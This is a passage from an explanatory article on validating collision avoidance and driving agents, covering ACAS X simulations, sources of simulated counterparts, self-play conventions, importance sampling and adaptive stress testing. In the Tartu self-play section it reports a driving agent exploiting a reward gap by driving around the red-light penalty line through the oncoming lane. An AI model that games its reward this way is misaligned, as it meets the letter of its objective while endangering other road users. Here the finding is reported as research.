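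The safety of ACAS X depended heavily on how crews responded. When the crew of the aircraft with the lower address ignored the system's instructions, the risk ratio rose almost twelvefold to 0.038, still about half the TCAS figure of 0.074. When one pilot responded two seconds late, the risk rose by about 130% with ACAS X and 35% with TCAS, though ACAS X remained the safer system.

### How much safer it is in simulation

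Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. They also wrote that it improves safety by 54%, which looks like a slip. Their risk ratios are 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, so 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains with ACAS X.

ACAS X did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways. It issued 10,363 instructions, 37% more than TCAS's 7,580 (the paper gives 38%). The designers had left these approaches out of the optimisation because they are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake. Without information about these approaches, the program could not distinguish a pilot about to land on the next runway from one who might drift across. A variant, ACAS Xo, now handles such procedures separately.

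EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, tested a later version of ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, in simulated encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. The collision risk was 16% to 24% lower than with TCAS when the pilots followed instructions and about 47% lower when one pilot did not. Alerts fell by about 60%. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa issued instructions in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the encounters where it issued none, the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from this.

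The American and European studies differ in airspace, software version and assumptions about pilots, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the smaller European gain. Even the figures for TCAS vary with the simulation. When both crews followed the advisories of version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained a risk ratio of 1.59% in one study, while Asmar and Kochenderfer, who worked at the same laboratory, obtained 0.88% in another. These simulations provide better evidence about which of two systems is safer than about how safe either one is.

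The largest uncertainty is how often pilots follow the system's instructions. The 62-fold reduction is for crews that always comply, but *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of recorded instructions in which pilots responded to only 56%. If two crews each ignored 44% of instructions, independently of each other and of the danger, both would do so in 19% of encounters, and no system could reduce the risk by more than about fivefold. The true limit is probably higher, since many of the recorded instructions were needless and a crew that sees a real threat is more likely to act.

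Sybert Stroeve, a safety researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, later examined a possible side effect of designing a system in simulation. The usual method is to run each encounter once with perfect altitude readings, then add measurement errors to the final separation. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve instead included the errors during the encounter, so that they could change the system's instructions. For encounters with horizontal turns, this raised the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision by 5.6% with TCAS and by 63% with ACAS Xa. For encounters with changes in vertical rate, the increases were 8% and 20%.

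Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to their own simulator. This is plausible but unproven, and ACAS Xa still had a lower basic risk than TCAS in most types of encounter that involved manoeuvres. How the pilots behaved mattered much more than which system they used. In one simulated encounter, a pilot's slow response caused a near mid-air collision that would not have happened if the pilot had done nothing. By the time the pilot began to level off, the other aircraft had already reversed to a climb.

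Simulation can also miss failures altogether, so researchers search for them, as in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, and use mathematical proof. Earlier proofs assumed that the counterpart flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the counterpart can manoeuvre freely within acceleration limits, and identifies situations from which the agent can always avoid a near mid-air collision. It doesn't prove that ACAS X always finds the right manoeuvre, because checking the system's table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases.

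### From test flights to airline service

Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS Xa was used in real aircraft. In two series of test flights, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, always with safe separation. These flights revealed several performance problems and gave the engineers data to correct their simulation tools. Airline pilots then used the system on ordinary flights across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

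Neither trial could measure the risk of a collision, because mid-air collisions are so rare that a few hundred planned encounters and nine months of flying provide almost no information about their rate. The flights could test whether the sensors, software and pilots behaved as the simulator assumed, and in some respects they did not.

ACAS X is now an approved but optional alternative to TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepts both, and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets operators carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. According to a draft EASA rule, ACAS Xa is the only ACAS X variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace. A year after the Potomac collision, FlightGlobal reported that a bill before the US Congress would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X, which suggests that its use was still limited.

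Both systems broadcast a report whenever they issue an instruction, so regulators can monitor them in service. For TCAS, these reports revealed the needless alerts that ACAS X was meant to reduce. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in the same way, partly because its encounter model did not include future changes in air traffic. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe what monitoring had found about TCAS but give no such results for ACAS X. The evidence for ACAS X's advantage therefore still comes mainly from simulations and trials.

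### The Potomac collision

The TCAS logic worked as designed in the Potomac collision of January 2025. TCAS restricts instructions at low altitude, and ACAS Xa does the same. In the prototype that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, every instruction at low altitude has an infinite cost, which nothing in the table can outweigh. One reason for the restriction is that an aircraft near the ground has little room to descend. Experience during the first trials of TCAS in airline service also led the designers to raise the altitude below which it gives no instructions.

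Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told a hearing in July 2025 that either system would have given the jet's crew only a warning of nearby traffic. The crew would have received an instruction to climb or descend only if the designers had lowered the altitude limit. FlightGlobal reports that Suchy also presented a simulation in which the helicopter carried a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters. Its crew would have received a traffic warning 73 seconds before the collision.

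Suchy said that this significantly reduced the risk, and 73 seconds is much longer than the five seconds designers allow a pilot to respond to an instruction. But a traffic warning only shows a crew where to look, and they have to choose the manoeuvre themselves. The simulation also reconstructs a single known accident, so it cannot show how often the same system would distract helicopter crews who fly past airliners every day. Developers have begun flight-testing ACAS Xr. Reliable Robotics' *GBDAA Final Report* describes scripted encounters with a Cessna and a small drone.

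### Why the problem was tractable

With only five variables, a computer can examine every combination of their values. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that each additional aircraft would add at least three more variables. On their grid, a second counterpart with its own altitude, vertical rate and time to conflict would raise the number of states from 15 million to about 480 billion. ACAS X therefore calculates the costs for each counterpart separately and combines them.

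When there are several other aircraft, the way ACAS X combines the costs for each one can change its decision. In an example from Asmar and Kochenderfer, climbing has a cost of 11 with respect to one aircraft and 0 with respect to another, while descending has costs of 7 and 8. Adding the costs favours climbing (11 against 15). ACAS X instead compares the worst cost for each action, which favours descending (8 against 11). This is a sensible approximation, but it loses the guarantee of optimality that dynamic programming gives for a single other aircraft.

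It also helps that there are only two vertical directions and that the aircraft should always take opposite ones. Turning is more complicated because the right combination depends on the encounter. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, such as to their right, but an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it, and the best combination for crossing paths is less clear. ACAS Xu, a version for drones that can also issue turn instructions, needs a separate table to choose the coordination message. In one of Stroeve's simulations, two drones on converging paths both followed ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear and kept forcing each other off course, and neither got past.

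Common standards made the counterpart easier to predict. Industry bodies in the United States and Europe publish the same specification for every manufacturer, down to the program code, and distribute the ACAS X table with it. The rules also require pilots to follow the system's instructions over a controller's, and controllers to stop directing an aircraft once they know it is responding to an instruction from the system. These requirements address the conflict at Überlingen more directly than any change to the software. The specification omits the decision model and penalties that the designers used to compute the table, so an outside researcher can test the policy but cannot readily recompute it under different assumptions.

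Both crews also want to avoid a collision, so neither has a reason to lie about its altitude or to promise a descent and then climb. The least cooperative counterpart in these studies is a pilot who ignores an instruction, and even that raised the risk about ninefold to twelvefold in Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations of ACAS X. The coordination messages include checks for transmission errors, but the rule for choosing directions relies on the other aircraft sending truthful messages.

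## Modelling the other agents

The designers of ACAS X could use a very simple model of the other aircraft because common standards and coordination messages largely govern how aircraft respond to each other. Drivers, pedestrians and other companies' software follow no such shared specification. Engineers who train an agent to meet them must choose a source for its simulated counterparts, and each of the usual sources fails in a different way when the encounter is rare.

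| Source of counterparts | Data it needs | Failure in a rare encounter | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Recordings of similar encounters | The counterpart ignores what the agent does | Cars drive into the agent from behind; scores change once the traffic reacts |
| Hand-written rules | Little, beyond an expert's knowledge | The rules don't cover the situation | Gridlock, and collisions that no driver could avoid |
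| Imitation of recorded behaviour | Hours to months of recordings | The recordings hold few such moments, so the model guesses | Lifelike traffic that crashes too often |
| Self-play | None about the counterparts | The agent relies on habits that only its copies share | High scores with copies, low scores with strangers |
| A varied population | Ready-made partners, or a way to generate them | The real counterpart is unlike any of them | Low scores with partners built by another method |

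### Replayed recordings

In replay simulation, the trained agent controls one vehicle in a recorded scene while every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. Suppose the recorded driver was travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The agent, now driving the front car, notices a child near the kerb and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Nobody braked in the recording, so the car behind keeps its speed and hits the agent 2.8 seconds later. A real driver who braked equally hard after a one-second delay would have stopped five metres short of the agent.

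A simulated car that replays a recorded drive doesn't react to the agent. If the agent brakes for a child and the replayed car behind runs into it, the agent learns that braking for a child causes a crash. Replay can also make bad driving look safe. If the recorded car happened to slow down, an agent that cuts in front of it learns that other drivers make room. Both errors are worst in rare encounters, because avoiding a collision usually means doing something that the recorded driver didn't do.

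Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replay to stepping into a video where the traffic doesn't react to the viewer. In closed-loop simulation, the traffic does react. In Waymo's example of a rare event, a vehicle suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway, and the surrounding traffic responds when Waymo's car swerves or brakes to avoid it. Waymo considers this feedback essential for reinforcement learning, because an agent can't learn the consequences of its actions from traffic that doesn't respond to them.

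Waymo's argument is qualitative, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained some driving agents directly against replayed human traffic. These agents caused a collision in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes where copies of the same agent drove all the vehicles. The best self-play agents showed the opposite pattern, causing a collision in 0.6% to 0.8% of replayed scenes and in 0.2% or less of scenes with copies. The test with copies favours self-play agents because they trained under those conditions. The safest reading is that each agent did best in the kind of traffic it had trained with, so a developer who tested only in replay would have picked the agents that coped worst with reactive traffic.

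*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a reference result on the driving benchmark nuPlan in which the tested car follows the path a human driver actually took, while the simulated traffic reacts to it. This replayed car scores 85.7 out of 100 for avoiding collisions it causes, against 99.0 for the paper's learned agent. The human's path was presumably safe when it was driven, but only given what the other road users did at the time.

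### Rules and imitation

The usual hand-written model of another driver in traffic simulation is the Intelligent Driver Model. It accelerates the car towards a desired speed and slows it down to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, while a second rule keeps the car on its path. The model needs no recordings, and anyone can read the rules to see why a simulated car acted as it did. But its rule only considers the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't cover a car approaching from the side.

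Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) encountered these limits in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* when they tested their driving agent, Gigaflow, in 44,097 short scenes with rule-driven traffic. They examined all 187 of the agent's collisions and judged that 104 were unavoidable because of what the rule-driven cars did, such as swerving into the agent. Another 78 scenes began with the agent already touching something, usually a pedestrian. That left five that the agent caused and could have avoided. On another benchmark, CARLA, a third of the agent's recorded infractions came from gridlock among the rule-driven cars. The researchers were grading their own agent, though they published videos of all the infractions. An agent trained among such cars could learn to guard against swerves that no human driver makes.

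An imitation model learns from recordings to predict what a road user will do next, and then generates traffic one step at a time. Cornelisse and colleagues trained one called SMART on different amounts of data. When it drove a single car among replayed vehicles, it caused a collision in 25% of scenes after training on ten minutes of driving and in 1.6% after training on 52 days. When the 52-day model drove every vehicle, 6.1% of them collided. Small prediction errors take such a model into situations that the recordings don't contain, where its next predictions are worse. A rare encounter starts in such a situation. Adding more recordings helps only slowly, and Wu and colleagues point out that a large public dataset from Waymo still has very few cyclists.

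The usual test of imitation models can hide this failure. It scores realism by how closely the speeds, distances and collisions in simulated traffic match those in recordings. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) found that CAT-K, the imitation model with the highest realism score in their comparison, had a collision rate of 6%, while their own agents scored lower on realism but had a collision rate of 3.6%. They also describe a scene in which an agent that legally continued along a road scored lower because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Where sensor errors made recorded vehicles appear to collide, agents scored higher if they collided too.

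### Gigaflow: self-play on a large scale

Self-play needs no recordings, because the agent trains with copies of itself. The driving simulator Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world uses one of eight maps, which the program randomly stretches, shears or mirrors, and holds up to 150 agents travelling to random destinations. Nobody scripted any scenes, and the agents saw no human driving. A single neural network with six million parameters controls every agent, including cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

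Identical copies would give each other little variety, so the program varies them. Each agent gets its own dimensions and handling, so a compact car can make a U-turn where a longer vehicle needs a three-point turn. Each also gets its own weights for the parts of its reward, such as reaching destinations, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. Agents with a low weight on red lights tend to run them, and a rare few drive against the traffic. Each agent can observe its own weights but not the others', so it has to be ready for both cautious and reckless drivers.

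A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The developers put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run. Most of the driving was uneventful, so the program discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This filtering is a practical response to the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe.

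The finished network beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against about 92 for the best planners designed for that test. In nuPlan and in Waymax, the benchmark with the 44,097 scenes, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, although the paper's abstract says that the agent drove among human drivers. In Waymax the other cars followed paths that human drivers had taken, but the model set their speeds. The tests still show that the agent could handle other agents it had never trained with.

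Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the agent drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in the test was a copy of the agent, and the researchers had set all the copies to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances to their movement. The result is therefore weak evidence of how safely the agent would drive among people.

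The Waymax test gives an idea of how much the conditions affect the collision rate. Each scene covered less than 100 metres, so the five avoidable collisions happened in at most 4,410 km, or one per 880 km. That is over 3,000 times the incident rate among careful copies. The other agents explain only part of the difference, because the benchmark scenes also have many merges and turns across traffic, and faulty sensor data contributed to some of the five collisions.

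### What emerged and what broke in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's approach for a car that the researchers hope to drive in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice, 57 and 630 simulated years. On CARLA's standard routes the better one scored 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. On Waymax the gap was much smaller, 96.4 against 99.2.

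The agent learned several skills that nobody had programmed. In 127 of 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane in time. It also gave way to a pedestrian on a crosswalk in 85% of trials, although it wasn't explicitly rewarded for doing so. It usually gave way by driving across behind the pedestrian, and stopped before the crosswalk in only 14% of trials. In the 15% of trials where it didn't give way, it drove across in front of the pedestrian.

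The researchers then had two copies approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions in 63 scenes, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the line from the agents changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had found a safe way to decide who goes first, but it did not depend on traffic law. A human driver on the main road would expect priority, but the car on the side road would sometimes not stop.

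Other failures came from gaps in the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the agent for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the agent drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the other 84% came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also counts cars that have crossed the line but are not fully in the junction when the light turns red. The agent rarely stopped at stop signs unless another car was coming, because it had no reward for stopping.

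The agent also depended on others to cooperate. When it pulled out to overtake on a CARLA route and met an oncoming car, both braked and then neither moved. Data from training suggests why depending on others works among copies of the agent. Each vehicle drew its collision penalty at random between 0 and 1, so 19% of pairs should include a vehicle with a penalty below 0.1. Such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions, and it made little difference how careful the other vehicle was. The agent needed the other driver to be careful too, and in training most were at least fairly careful.

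Sisask and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from the smaller networks, the shorter training or the different map. They were also puzzled that Gigaflow had so few red-light violations with what appears to be a very similar reward. They concluded that their agent still collided too often and followed the rules too inconsistently for real traffic.

### Building stranger worlds

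TerraZero, from the simulation company Applied Intuition, adds road users that self-play would not produce. It places agents at random on real maps from recorded data, then adds parked trucks, crashed cars, roadworks, and pedestrians who step into the road between crossings. Some of the other cars use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model that can switch between cautious and assertive driving within a scene. Wu and colleagues included these scripted agents partly so that the network would not train only against itself.

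The agent scored 94.2 on nuPlan, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. The difference was larger on InterPlan, a set of 80 scenes with roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and other unusual situations, where the agent scored 70.9 and the best earlier planner scored 63.7. A rule-based planner that scores 92 on nuPlan scores only 42 on InterPlan. Wu and colleagues attribute their agent's result to the constructed scenes, which is plausible, but the effect of the scenes is hard to separate from that of other differences between the planners. They also say that InterPlan's situations resemble those in training. The result is therefore good evidence that constructing a rare encounter helps an agent handle it, but weaker evidence that the training helps with encounters nobody thought to construct.

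### Anchoring self-play to human behaviour

Another remedy is to keep self-play but penalise the agent for behaving unlike a person. SPACeR starts with an imitation model π_ref, trained on human driving, and compares its action probabilities with those of the agent's policy π at every step. The penalty is a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π_ref(a)], summed over the actions a.

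Suppose human drivers in some situation brake 90% of the time and accelerate 10% of the time. An agent that does the same has a divergence of 0. An agent that always brakes has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, and one that always accelerates has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. The agent can still do unusual things, but only where the reward makes up for the penalty.

Anchoring raised the realism score from 0.710 to 0.741, close to CAT-K's 0.766, and the anchored agents ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models. They also drove closer to the recorded paths, averaging 4.1 metres away instead of 12.7. Their collision rate fell only slightly, from 3.8% to 3.6%. The quality of the human reference model mattered surprisingly little, as agents anchored to one that scored only 0.636 still reached 0.732.

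To test how little human data was enough, Cornelisse and colleagues anchored their agents to a model trained on 30 minutes of driving and trained them with 20 billion steps of self-play. Among replayed human traffic, the anchored agents caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for agents without the anchor, but they left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6%. Their collisions were also less severe. The agents without an anchor caused 213 collisions in 10,000 scenes, and 23% of these involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour. The best anchored agents caused 62, and 2% of these involved a change that large. They also drove more patiently, taking 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the agents without an anchor.

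The test may exaggerate the benefit, since replayed cars behave most believably towards an agent that drives like the person it replaced. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how well the results carry over to real roads. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored agents' collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

An anchor could even do harm in an emergency. If the human model gives the only manoeuvre that avoids a crash a probability of one in a thousand, always choosing it gives a divergence of about 6.9, three times that of always accelerating in the example. Half an hour of ordinary driving contains hardly any emergencies, so the model's probabilities for them are mostly guesses. Developers would need to check that β is small enough for the collision penalty to outweigh the divergence penalty.

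A human anchor from one place can be useful in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on recordings of human driving in Boston and moved it to simulated streets in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination in 42% of scenes. After anchored self-play on a map of Singapore, without recordings of human driving there, it did so in over 90%. The map and its traffic directions supplied much of what the agent needed to know about local driving.

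### Conventions and strangers

Copies of one agent can settle on a convention that unfamiliar agents don't share, such as the rule that the eastbound aircraft always descends. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour, such as driving on the right, that is enough for them to coordinate once known.

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor and each must keep to its own left or its own right. They pass if they choose the same side and collide if they don't:

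| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | −1 |
| **Agent keeps right** | −1 | 1 |

Robots that one developer trains by self-play always keep to the same side, which is set by chance early in training, so their self-play score is a perfect 1. When robots from two developers who trained separately are paired, half the time they have learned the same side and score 1, and half the time they have learned opposite sides and score −1. The average cross-play score is therefore 0. Neither developer could have found this problem by testing its own robots together.

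*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers measure this. Researchers train the same program several times from different random starting points and put the scores of all pairings in a table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. A large difference between the two averages, here 1 − 0 = 1, indicates that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. A small difference does not prove that they cooperate well, because two robots that toss a coin would score 0 in both self-play and cross-play.

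The best-known remedy, Other-Play, trains each agent with a copy of itself and randomly relabels the copy's equivalent options. In the corridor, it would swap the partner's left and right half the time, so no choice of side would score more than 0 on average. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that this can leave agents with nothing to coordinate on, and proposes that they observe each other's attention during the encounter and settle on a shared choice. Other-Play works better when there is an option that both agents can single out. If the robots could also stop, and both scored 0.5 whenever either did, Other-Play robots would learn to stop and score 0.5 with both copies and strangers, while ordinary self-play robots would still score 1 with copies and 0 with strangers.

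Separate companies would also write their training programs differently, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences spoil the effect. They built 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai and kept the 11 that played competently with their own copies. Agents from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within chance. Developers might not need to share code, as long as they all agree to use the same method. However, Wolski and colleagues tested only one method in one game, and they did not study rivals who have made no such agreement.

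Conventions cause the most trouble where agents have to infer meaning from each other's actions. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that agents which score well together in Hanabi fail with partners trained separately. Driving agents have done better with agents they weren't trained with, as Gigaflow's benchmark results show. Lanes, road edges and the laws of motion rule out most alternative conventions, and Gigaflow's reward favoured driving in the lane's direction. The junctions in Tartu show what can happen where the reward doesn't favour one convention over another.

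### Practising with varied partners

A robot that has practised with partners that keep left and partners that keep right can learn to watch which way its partner leans and follow. Researchers call the general problem of cooperating with competent partners whose behaviour the agent doesn't know in advance ad hoc teamwork. The main difficulty is finding enough different partners. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) lists three sources: groups of similar strategies in recorded demonstrations, partners written by hand, and partners trained with different rewards. A fourth source is Fictitious Co-Play, which saves agents from several training runs at several stages so that the population includes both beginners and experts.

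The test partners have to be unfamiliar too. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, made this a standard procedure. It has more than 80 test scenarios, which place agents among others they did not meet in training, in games about sharing resources, dividing up tasks and returning favours. The tests revealed weaknesses that were not apparent from the agents' training scores.

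*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, compares training methods by testing agents in three games with partners they have not trained with. These partners were written by hand, trained by various methods or derived from human play. No training method was consistently best. Giving the agent a component that models its partner helped mainly when partners had distinct roles, such as one fetching ingredients while the other cooks.

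A low score may only mean that the partner is weak, so the library divides the agent's score by the best score anyone has achieved with that partner. If an agent scores 12 with each of two partners, and the best known scores are 15 and 24, its results are 0.8 and 0.5. The study found that the usual way of estimating the best score, training a new agent with that partner alone, often underestimates it. If the best possible score with the first partner is actually 20, the agent's result should have been 0.6, so published results calculated this way may be too high.

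These methods have limits that matter for rare encounters. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that agents trained with a population of partners often adapt poorly to behaviour outside it. Adapting also takes time, and two aircraft or cars on a collision course may have only a few seconds to observe each other. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) adds that training partners have mostly differed only in style. Two companies' systems in a crisis would also differ in their goals, and could fail to agree because each holds out for a different bargain.

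### Choosing counterparts when the real ones are unknown

No source of counterparts is best for every encounter, so it is sensible to combine several and keep one whole source out of training for the final test, because counterparts from the same source tend to miss the same behaviours. For example, an agent trained by self-play and with scripted characters could be tested with imitation models fitted to human behaviour. Where the physics, the law or the counterpart's goals are known, every simulated counterpart should conform to them, but the rest of its behaviour can vary widely.

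Averages are a poor basis for choosing between agents when the stakes are high. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 against three kinds of counterpart, and agent B scores 0.6 against all of them. A has the higher average, 0.67 compared with 0.6. But if nobody knows which kind the agent will meet, and a score of 0.2 means a fatal collision, B is the better choice. JaxAHT and similar tests weight every partner equally, which is convenient for research but unrelated to how often the agent would meet each one. Engineers can also search for the counterparts that harm the agent most, although these may be very unlikely.

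Some signs of a poor choice of counterpart appear before deployment, such as a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores or a ranking of candidate agents that changes with the simulated traffic. Chang and colleagues scored 38 planners in replay, among CAT-K cars and among their own SPACeR cars. The scores among SPACeR cars agreed less with the replay scores than those among CAT-K cars did, which they interpret as a sign that SPACeR cars react more. They may be right, but a simulator full of random errors would also produce scores that agree less with replay. Disagreement shows that the choice of counterpart matters, but observations of real counterparts are needed to tell which choice is better.

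Once the agent is in service, engineers can compare the behaviour of real counterparts with the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives a type of swerve a probability of one in 10,000 per encounter, and engineers see that swerve three times in the first 1,000 encounters. If the model were right, the expected number would be 0.1 and the chance of seeing three or more would be about one in 6,500, so the model is almost certainly wrong. Ordinary encounters can reveal a bad model in this way, but a model that fits them may still be wrong about the last seconds before a collision.

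## Making rare events frequent in simulation

A faithful simulation produces emergencies as rarely as the world does, so engineers have to make them more common for an agent to practise handling them. They can still calculate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use if they track how much more often each event occurs in the simulation than in reality. Engineers who only want failures to learn from can search for them directly, but then they don't know how likely each failure is in reality.

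### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps track of the change. Let x stand for everything random in one simulated encounter, such as the counterpart's starting speed and its later manoeuvres, and let p(x) be the probability of x under the encounter model. The program draws encounters from a different distribution q(x), in which failures are more common, and gives each one a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability over n trials is

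P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the trials i that end in failure.

Suppose the driver ahead of the agent brakes hard in one in 1,000 encounters, and the program raises this to one in two. Each trial with hard braking then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 40 of 1,000 trials end in a collision, all after hard braking, the estimate is 40 × 0.002/1,000, or 8 collisions per 100,000 encounters.

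Sampling from q can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, but q produces it in one trial out of ten. In the ideal case every failure has the same weight, 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the only uncertainty is how many failures occur. The expected number in n trials is 0.1n, with a standard deviation of √(0.09n), so the relative error is √(9/n). Reducing the error to 10% takes 900 trials, compared with about 100 million by plain sampling. Reducing it to 1% takes 90,000, while *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives 10 billion for plain sampling.

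In theory, one trial could be enough to estimate the failure probability. If q produced only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, every weight would equal the failure probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives this as the optimal distribution, but nobody can construct it without already knowing the failure probability. According to the survey, programs that try to approximate it need many examples of failure to learn from.

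Programs often find examples of rare failures in stages. For two aircraft, a program might begin with encounters in which they pass within 4,000 feet, fit a new distribution to those encounters, and repeat with smaller limits until it reaches 500 feet, the threshold for a near mid-air collision. This can stall if the worst failures start from manoeuvres that the current distribution rarely produces.

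### Failures that the sampler misses

The method is only reliable if q can produce every kind of failure. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, with 40% of failures caused by the counterpart braking and 60% by it cutting in. Under q, braking failures occur in one trial out of ten and cut-in failures never occur. After 900 trials, the estimate is 0.4 in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. Running 9,000 trials would reduce the apparent error to about 3%, but the estimate would still be 60% too low.

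Being able to produce the missing failures hardly helps if the sampler produces them less often than they occur in reality. Suppose it produces a cut-in failure once in 10 million trials, when the true rate is 6 in 10 million. Each such failure gets a weight of 6, and the estimate is now correct when averaged over endless runs. But only about one run in 11,000 would contain a cut-in failure, and that run would put the failure probability at about one in 150. All the other runs would give the same underestimate as before, with just as little apparent uncertainty.

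*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that the results may not reveal this error. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates the error on a problem with two variables and three separate failure regions. Samplers that concentrated on known failures missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A sampler that spread more of its trials far from the known failures was more likely to find it. If this can happen with two variables, it is a serious risk in a traffic scene with hundreds.

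One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the trials, λ, from the ordinary encounter model. Then q(x) is at least λp(x), and no weight can exceed 1/λ, or 10 if the share is a tenth. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also uses a mixture of distributions to keep the weights bounded. The bound stops a single trial from dominating the estimate, but 90 ordinary trials out of 900 are far too few to find a one-in-a-million failure that the other trials miss.

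The bound also disappears if the program mixes the distributions separately at every time step, because the weight of an encounter is the product of the weights of its steps. Twenty steps with a weight of 2 each give a total weight of about a million.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing doesn't estimate how often a system fails. It looks for the likeliest way for the system to fail. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, explain it with a self-driving car that is 35 metres from a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps towards the road. A reinforcement learning program, the learner, controls the disturbances and the car is the system under test. One round goes as follows:

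1. The learner chooses how the pedestrian moves in the next time step and how large the errors in the car's sensors are.
2. The simulator applies these disturbances and the car reacts.
3. The simulator tells the learner how probable the disturbances were and whether the car has hit the pedestrian.
4. The learner receives a reward, and the round repeats until there is a collision or time runs out.

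The reward for each ordinary step is log P(a), where P(a) is the probability of the disturbance a. A collision ends the encounter with no further penalty. If time runs out without a collision, the learner receives a penalty of 100,000 plus an amount that grows with the distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term steers early attempts towards near misses.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward measures how likely the whole sequence was. Suppose one collision takes three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, for a total of −6.9. Another takes one disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 and two with a probability of 0.9, for a total of −9.4. The first sequence is about 12 times as likely, so the learner gets a higher reward for it, but even the second earns far more than a sequence with no collision.

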